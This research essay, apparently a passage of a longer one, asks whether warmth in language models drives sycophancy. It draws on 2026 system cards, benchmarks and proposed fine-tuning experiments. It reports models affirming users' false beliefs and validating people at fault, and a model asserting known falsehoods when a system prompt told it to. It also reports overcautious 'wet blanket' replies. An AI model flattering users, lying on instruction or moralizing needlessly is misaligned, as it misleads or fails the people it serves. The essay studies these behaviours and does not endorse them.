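Anthropic's system cards contain the most direct evidence, because the company's automated audit scores warmth and sycophancy in the same conversations. The April 2026 audit for Claude Mythos Preview ran about 2,300 simulated investigations of each model. Anthropic defined sycophancy as unprompted "excessive praise or validation of bad ideas". Its definition of warmth was a positive attitude toward the user, including while disagreeing where appropriate, so a model could score well on warmth without giving in.

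Mythos Preview improved on "essentially all" of the safety and alignment measures, which include sycophancy. The card gives the scores only in charts, but *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a third-party summary, puts warmth at about 6.6 to 6.9 out of 10 for Mythos Preview and the earlier models. If sycophancy fell while warmth stayed about the same, the two can't be strictly linked.

The same judge model scored both warmth and sycophancy, which could bias the result either way. If the judge mistook agreement for warmth, it would have underrated the warmth of the less sycophantic model. It would have overrated that model's warmth if it gave good replies high marks for everything. Anthropic used two judges, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview itself, and found the same overall trends, but both judges were Claude models.

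In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, the warm and deferential model in the values study, but gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. This resembles the steering experiments in which reducing sycophancy made replies colder or harsher, though the side effect seems much smaller here.

Low sycophancy doesn't guarantee candour either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model released in September, describes the model as less sycophantic overall than its predecessors but less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. It was less honest because it more often followed system prompts that told it to assert something it knew to be false, when it judged the falsehood fairly harmless.

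The September card also says that most of the audit's conversations are in English. In the values study, Claude was most cautious in English, which was also among the languages in which it was most rigorous. An audit in Hindi or Arabic might find more warmth, more sycophancy or both.

### Comparisons across developers

Several public tests compare models from different companies, but most score only sycophancy. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), an open-source version of its audit, scores 362 conversations per model. Its judges come from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which makes favouritism less of a concern, but nearly all of its measures are of harms and none is of warmth. Anthropic has also released a test of delusional sycophancy covering 16 models, which doesn't measure warmth either.

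These tests don't include warmth scores, but they show how much training matters. In the first Petri results, from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest sycophancy score, about a fifth of the highest scores, which were those of Gemini 2.5 Flash and an older Claude model, Opus 3. Anthropic had therefore produced models near both ends of the range.

Spiral-Bench tests whether models reinforce delusional thinking and gives each a safety score from 0 to 100. According to The Decoder, GPT-5 and o3 scored above 86, while DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 22.4. The benchmark's developer called gpt-oss-120B "the cold shower" for its blunt answers. But Spiral-Bench marks a model down not only for affirming delusions but also for stirring up emotions and for excessive flattery, so a cold style may directly raise its score.

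EQ-Bench 3 comes closer to scoring both traits. It puts models through difficult role-plays, and a Claude model rates their responses from 0 to 10 on a list of features. "Warm" means friendly, kind and approachable in tone, "assertive" includes pushing back when needed, and "compliant" means willing to follow instructions or agree with the user. A model that scores high on both warmth and assertiveness may well be both warm and candid. The compliance score is less useful because it counts both obeying a reasonable request and accepting a false claim as compliance.

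No one seems to have published a correlation between warmth and false agreement across a large set of released models. The closest substitute is Pulipaka and colleagues' comparison of eight models, described near the start. Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy failure rate was more than twice GPT-6-Astra's, although both nearly always acknowledged users' feelings accurately. So models that are about equally attentive to feelings can differ greatly in how often they give in. Even GPT-6-Astra failed in more than a quarter of cases, so it isn't clearly candid without special instructions.

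### Why a correlation would be hard to interpret

With eight independent models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and with 16 it has to exceed about 0.50. But models from one company are not independent, because they share data, methods and goals. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) measured how much six models shifted with the way a user framed a question. On posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, three Claude models scored between 0.13 and 0.22 when the user made a plain statement, while Llama, Mistral and Gemma scored between 0.36 and 0.70. Counting the three Claude models separately would treat one company's approach as three independent findings.

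The gap also depended on wording. When the user phrased the framing as a forceful imperative, Claude Opus scored 0.51, slightly above Gemma's 0.49. Similarly, results on Syco-bench's four tests of sycophancy were only weakly related, so a model can look candid on one test and sycophantic on another.

Weak agreement between tests would also hide a real link with warmth. In the standard formula from psychological testing,

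observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of S × reliability of W),

where reliability is the share of the variation in a score that reflects the trait itself. Suppose that two sycophancy tests correlate at 0.25, so that each has a reliability of about 0.25 as a measure of what they have in common. Even if a researcher measured warmth perfectly, a true correlation of 0.6 would then appear as 0.3, far too small to detect with eight models.

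Judges could create the opposite error, a correlation where no link exists. AI judges may share the human tendency, described earlier, to see empathy and sycophancy in the same replies. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* also had AI models fill in its questionnaire, but each model rated each conversation only once, so the paper can't show how stable those ratings are. SocioT Warmth needs no judge, but it has the length problem that Shi and colleagues found.

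More capable models may also be less sycophantic because they are better at noticing when a user is wrong. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's improvements partly to changes in training and partly to the stronger model's "increased capacity for discernment". Warmth could still have made the model more sycophantic, with better judgment offsetting the effect. A comparison of released models would need to separate the effect of warmth from that of better judgment. Even among 13 small models, Shah and colleagues found that the link between agreeableness and agreement varied from strongly positive to negative.

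## Which experiments could decide between the two explanations?

The most useful experiment would be to train copies of one model to use different tones, while separately varying whether the training examples correct false beliefs, affirm them or contain none. This would show whether warmth alone makes a model more sycophantic, and whether examples of warm correction prevent that. Researchers could run this experiment today with open models, but no one appears to have done so. They would need further tests on base models or pretraining data to find out where the link comes from.

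### Nine versions of one model

The design crosses three tones (warm, neutral and cold) with three treatments of false beliefs, which gives nine training sets built on the same questions. One question might be whether people use only 10% of their brains. In the "absent" sets, the user just asks the question. In the "corrected" and "affirmed" sets, the user also says they think the answer is yes. The reply in the "corrected" sets explains that people use nearly all of the brain, while the reply in the "affirmed" sets agrees with the user.

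One language model should write all the replies, because a model trained on them can pick up the writer's habits even when no single reply shows those habits. Blank and colleagues trained 15 models on preference data from different pairs of writers. The log ratio of the two writers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' sycophancy. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious examples barely helped. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies alone passed on less than half as much sycophancy, so the risk is smaller in this experiment. The team should still repeat it with a second writer.

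The replies also need to match in content and length. The writer could list the facts for each reply, then express the same list in all three tones. People who don't know the purpose of the experiment should check that the warm corrections are as clear as the cold ones. If "nearly all of it" becomes "perhaps a bit more than that" in the warm set, the model will learn vagueness along with warmth. A second warm style, based on humour or patience, would show whether any increase in sycophancy depends on validating language.

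The absent sets should contain no user beliefs, not even true ones. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model, Gemma 2B, on 1,000 math exchanges in which the user's answer was always right and the reply praised the user and confirmed the answer. The model then confirmed wrong answers too, although it had seen none in training. Something similar could have happened in the *Nature* study if most of the ShareGPT users who stated a belief were right.

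After training, each model would answer new questions in which the user states no belief, a false belief or a true belief. The questions with true beliefs would show whether a model has just learned to contradict everyone. Human raters should score warmth, because SocioT Warmth partly measures response length.

### What the warm models would show

The table gives the predictions for the two most informative comparisons, with the middle position listed as "default link".

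| Warm model compared with its neutral counterpart | Strict intrinsic link | Default link | Artifact of the warm examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| No false beliefs in training | More sycophantic | More sycophantic | About the same |
| False beliefs corrected in training | More sycophantic | About the same | About the same |

In the first row, the examples don't show whether a warm speaker agrees with people who are wrong. If the warm model still becomes more sycophantic, it must have associated warmth with sycophancy beforehand. That would count against the idea that hidden agreement in the warm examples creates the link, but the model's developer could still have created the link in earlier assistant training.

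The experiment in the second row tests whether the link survives correction training, which gives the model clear evidence against it. Suppose that, without false beliefs in the training data, the neutral model loses 8 points of accuracy when a user states a false belief, and the warm model loses 12. If both lose only 3 points after correction training, the extra loss from warmth has fallen from 4 points to zero, as the default account predicts. If the neutral model loses 3 points but the warm model still loses 7, the stricter account looks better.

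The affirmed sets would mainly show how much sycophancy this kind of training can teach, and so whether the test can detect it. The cold affirmed set would also test the link in reverse. If a model trained to agree curtly becomes friendlier in other conversations, it associates agreement with warmth even without training to be warm.

### How many questions would it take?

Suppose that, when users state a false belief, the neutral model gets 20% of questions wrong and the warm model 24%. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of questions needed in each arm is

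n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

≈ 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1824) / 0.0016 ≈ 1,680.

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Pulipaka and colleagues score both sycophancy and the acknowledgement of feelings in the same benchmark, as this experiment requires, but they have only 390 scenarios for sycophancy and 110 for the acknowledgement of feelings.

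Separating sycophancy from general error takes more data because it means comparing the warm–neutral gap with and without a false belief, which combines the uncertainty of four error rates instead of two. Detecting an interaction of 4 points takes roughly 3,250 questions per cell, about twice as many as a comparison of two rates. Testing whether correction training changes that interaction involves eight rates and takes about 6,400 questions per cell.

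If every model answers the same questions and the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the first figure falls from 1,680 to about 840. The team could also use only questions that every model gets right when the user states no belief, as Blank and colleagues did with 1,000 questions from MMLU. This removes general error from the comparison, but it may also exclude the questions where models are unsure and a user can most easily sway them.

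The number of training runs may matter more than the number of questions. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, repeated the same reinforcement learning recipe with different random seeds. On one measure of agreement, the change from the original model was 13.4 points in one run and 6.4 in another. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of σ points, detecting a 4-point difference takes about

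2 × 7.85 × σ² / 4²

runs per arm, however many questions each model answers. That is nine runs if σ is 3 and 25 if σ is 5. Supervised fine-tuning may vary less, but one run per arm would be hard to interpret.

Showing that warmth has no effect is harder still, because a non-significant result might only mean the experiment was too small. The team would have to decide in advance what difference is too small to matter. Ruling out a difference larger than 2 points in either direction would take about 6,850 questions per arm if the true difference is zero.

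### Tests that look for the source

These tests change or examine the stages at which the link could have formed.

| Test | If the link is intrinsic | If it is an artifact | Possible with open models now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a base model to be warm | Sycophancy rises about as much as in the finished assistant | Sycophancy rises little until assistant training | Yes |
| Remove warm but accommodating text before pretraining | The coupling weakens | The coupling stays the same if later training does | Yes, but expensive |
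| Change only the reward weights | Rewarding warmth alone raises agreement in nearly every model | Agreement rises with some data and raters but not others | Yes |
| Measure the coupling at many checkpoints | It appears while the model is learning from human text | It appears with instruction data or assistant training | Yes, with models such as OLMo 3 |
| Repeat the work in languages with different norms of directness | It is weaker where friendly speakers contradict each other more freely | It follows the fine-tuning data in every language | Partly |

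The base-model test would probably be the most informative for the effort involved. A team could train the base model on the neutral and warm sets that contain no false beliefs, which would also teach it to answer questions. The base model should be one pretrained on a corpus with little chatbot text.

The pretraining test has a precedent on a different subject. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only the amount of text about AI in the training data. Each run took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours. Removing most discussion of AI reduced how often the base model chose the harmful option from 45% of test scenarios to 31%. Adding synthetic stories about well-behaved AI, at about 1% of the data, lowered the rate to 9%.

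Adding good examples therefore worked better than removing bad ones. A similar experiment on warmth could add stories about kind people who disagree and remove accommodating text. It might need much less compute, because Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by changing only the last tenth of the base model's training.

Removing the right text would be difficult, though. Tice and colleagues could find discussion of AI with lists of keywords, but keywords can't identify passages in which a friendly person avoids saying "you're wrong". Researchers would need a classifier to find those passages, and a control model trained with an equal amount of other warm text removed. Without the control, a weaker coupling might only mean that the model had learned less about warmth.

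Many checkpoints are available (Huang and Cai tested 741), but existing studies measure only how sycophantic each one is. To measure the link between warmth and sycophancy, researchers would have to make each selected checkpoint warmer and test it again. The early checkpoints should be close together, because in an experiment Huang and Cai cite, OLMo 2 began to follow a user's suggested answer within a few billion tokens (pieces of text).

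The language test is the hardest to interpret, because behavior learned in one language carries over to others. Zhang and colleagues trained their models on Chinese conversations, and the resulting agreement showed up in English. Norms from English text could likewise affect a model's replies in a language with little training data. A clean test would need models trained mainly on one language each, and a separate measure of how directly speakers of that language disagree when they are being friendly.

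### An experiment that changed the users behind the reward

Zhang and colleagues came close to the reward test, but they varied the simulated users who give the reward rather than the reward's weights. In their reinforcement learning method, a language model plays users with emotional problems, and the reward is the user's mood at the end of the conversation. Some of these users privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. The team varied the share of such users from none to 50% and kept everything else the same.

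They tested the trained models on 1,000 posts from the Reddit forum described earlier. In half of the posts, the forum's readers had judged the poster to be at fault. The original model, Qwen2.5-7B, told 34% of these posters that they were not in the wrong. After training with no validation-seeking users, the rate was 34% to 36%. The rate rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the share of validation-seeking users.

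Asking for honesty barely protected users. Averaged over the models trained with 24.6% or 50% validation-seekers, endorsement of posters at fault rose by 11 points when the posters asked to be told if they were wrong, and by 13 points when they didn't. The models had no information during training about what each user wanted, so they became more agreeable with everyone.

The team also checked whether the models had become worse at telling who was at fault. If H is the share of blameless posters that a model endorses and F is the share of those at fault, two standard measures are

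discrimination = z(H) − z(F)

bar for agreeing = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve. The original model endorsed 61% of blameless posters and 34% of those at fault, which gives a discrimination of 0.69 and a bar of 0.07. Going from no validation-seekers to 50% lowered the bar by 0.46 and raised discrimination by 0.12. Together, these figures imply endorsement rates of about 79% and 49%. The models could still tell the two groups apart, but they needed less reason to agree. The crossed experiment should report both measures, since warmth could affect either one.

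These results are strong evidence that a developer's choice of users can control sycophancy, but they don't give a coupling ratio. On the validation score from Cheng and colleagues' framework, which Zhang and colleagues treat as a measure of emotional warmth, the trained models ranged from 8.4 points below the original to 1.8 above it. Scores on EQ-Bench 3 also showed no pattern. Sycophancy therefore rose with little or no increase in warmth. The models trained without validation-seekers also gained little or no warmth, so they don't show that extra warmth is harmless.

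### Blocking sycophancy during training

Another approach is to train a model on replies that are both warm and agreeable while preventing it from learning the agreeableness. Two existing techniques could prevent this learning. If the model still became fully warm, warmth and agreeableness would be separable in training.

The first experiment uses persona vectors, steering vectors that a program builds from a written description of a trait. *Toward Steering LLM Personality* describes how Runjin Chen and colleagues developed them in 2025 for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They added the sycophancy vector during fine-tuning to keep a model from learning sycophancy. Because the vector already supplied the trait, training shifted the weights less toward it, and the researchers removed the vector afterwards. This method reduced sycophancy without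 lowering MMLU scores, whereas subtracting the vector from a finished model did lower them.

Researchers can also use persona vectors to predict how training on a dataset will change a trait, by comparing the dataset's replies with the ones the model would have written. They could check the nine training sets this way for a hidden tendency to increase sycophancy.

In later tests, steering during training gave only partial protection against sycophancy. Tang, Murillo and colleagues trained three models on sycophantic data (*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, 2026). Without steering, all three scored at least 89% for sycophancy. With the strongest steering, Llama-3.1-8B scored 27.9%, Qwen2.5-7B 59.8% and Qwen2.5-14B 76.4%.

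The second technique, inoculation prompting, uses training prompts that include an instruction to show the unwanted trait. The model can then associate the trait with the instruction, and shows less of it once the instruction is removed. In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods in Qwen2.5-7B. After training on sycophantic data, the model scored 94.1 out of 100 for sycophancy with no protection, 56.2 with moderate steering, 41.1 with three alternating inoculation prompts, and an average of 5.6 with a single fixed prompt.

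None of these studies measured warmth alongside sycophancy, but Grant and colleagues tested whether the methods also block harmless traits. They trained the model on "evil" replies written entirely in capital letters. Steering lowered the evil score from 91.9 to 37.5, but it also cut the use of capitals from 99.4% to 50.8%, even though evil and capital letters have no natural connection. So if blocking sycophancy also reduced warmth, that wouldn't prove the two are naturally linked. A fair test would measure whether blocking sycophancy reduces warmth more than it reduces an unrelated trait in the same data.

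### What inoculation shows about linked traits

Inoculation can separate traits that always occur together in the training data. In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on replies that were all in Spanish and all in capitals. When the training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but often still used capitals. Tan and colleagues did not test warmth or sycophancy.

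Wichers and colleagues came closer with their math exchanges. Most training prompts telling Gemma to behave as if the user were correct reduced its later agreement with wrong answers. Prompts asking for praise reduced later praise, but mostly left agreement with wrong answers unchanged or increased it. So praise, which is only one part of warmth, was at least partly separable from agreement during training, as it was in the steering experiments by Vennemeyer and colleagues.

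In another test, two traits did not separate. The team trained GPT-4.1 mini on replies that were both empathetic and playful, with prompts that asked only for playfulness. The model learned neither trait. Wichers and colleagues explain that playful replies tend to be empathetic too, so the prompt had already produced much of the empathy. Their approximate rule is

change in a trait = k × (level in the training data − level the prompt already produces),

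where k was close to 1 in most of their 32 comparisons.

This suggests an inexpensive test for warmth. Suppose a model's warmth is 0.4 and the training replies have a warmth of 0.8. If a prompt asking for agreement leaves the model's warmth at 0.4, the model should gain 0.4 from training. If the same prompt raises its warmth to 0.6 before any training, the gain should be only 0.2. The shortfall would show how strongly the model already associates agreement with warmth. The test would be harder to run on a base model, because base models often ignore instructions.

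### Training on warm disagreement

Ibrahim and colleagues suggested training a model on warm corrections, but no published experiment appears to have done this and then measured both warmth and false agreement. The nearest attempt, by Shi and colleagues, measured both empathy and agreement with opinions, but its adaptive training taught firm corrections instead of warm ones. Anthropic published no warmth scores for its training on relationship advice.

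If training on warm disagreement worked, it would show only that new evidence can outweigh what a model learned before, not that the link had no source in human text. In the earlier example of warm and cold characters, the link came entirely from human writing, yet a single kind correction more than halved the share of accommodating characters.

The old association between warmth and sycophancy might also remain in the model. Tan and colleagues found that some system prompts could still bring out harmful behaviour that inoculation had seemed to prevent, and Tice and colleagues cite evidence that models tend to drift back towards habits from pretraining. To test for this, researchers could take two copies of a model that has learned to disagree warmly, then train one further on warm replies without any false beliefs and the other on the same replies in a neutral tone. If sycophancy returned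 only in the warm copy, the association would have survived the corrections. To find out whether the association came from human writing, researchers would still need to run the same test on a model that had never had ordinary assistant training.
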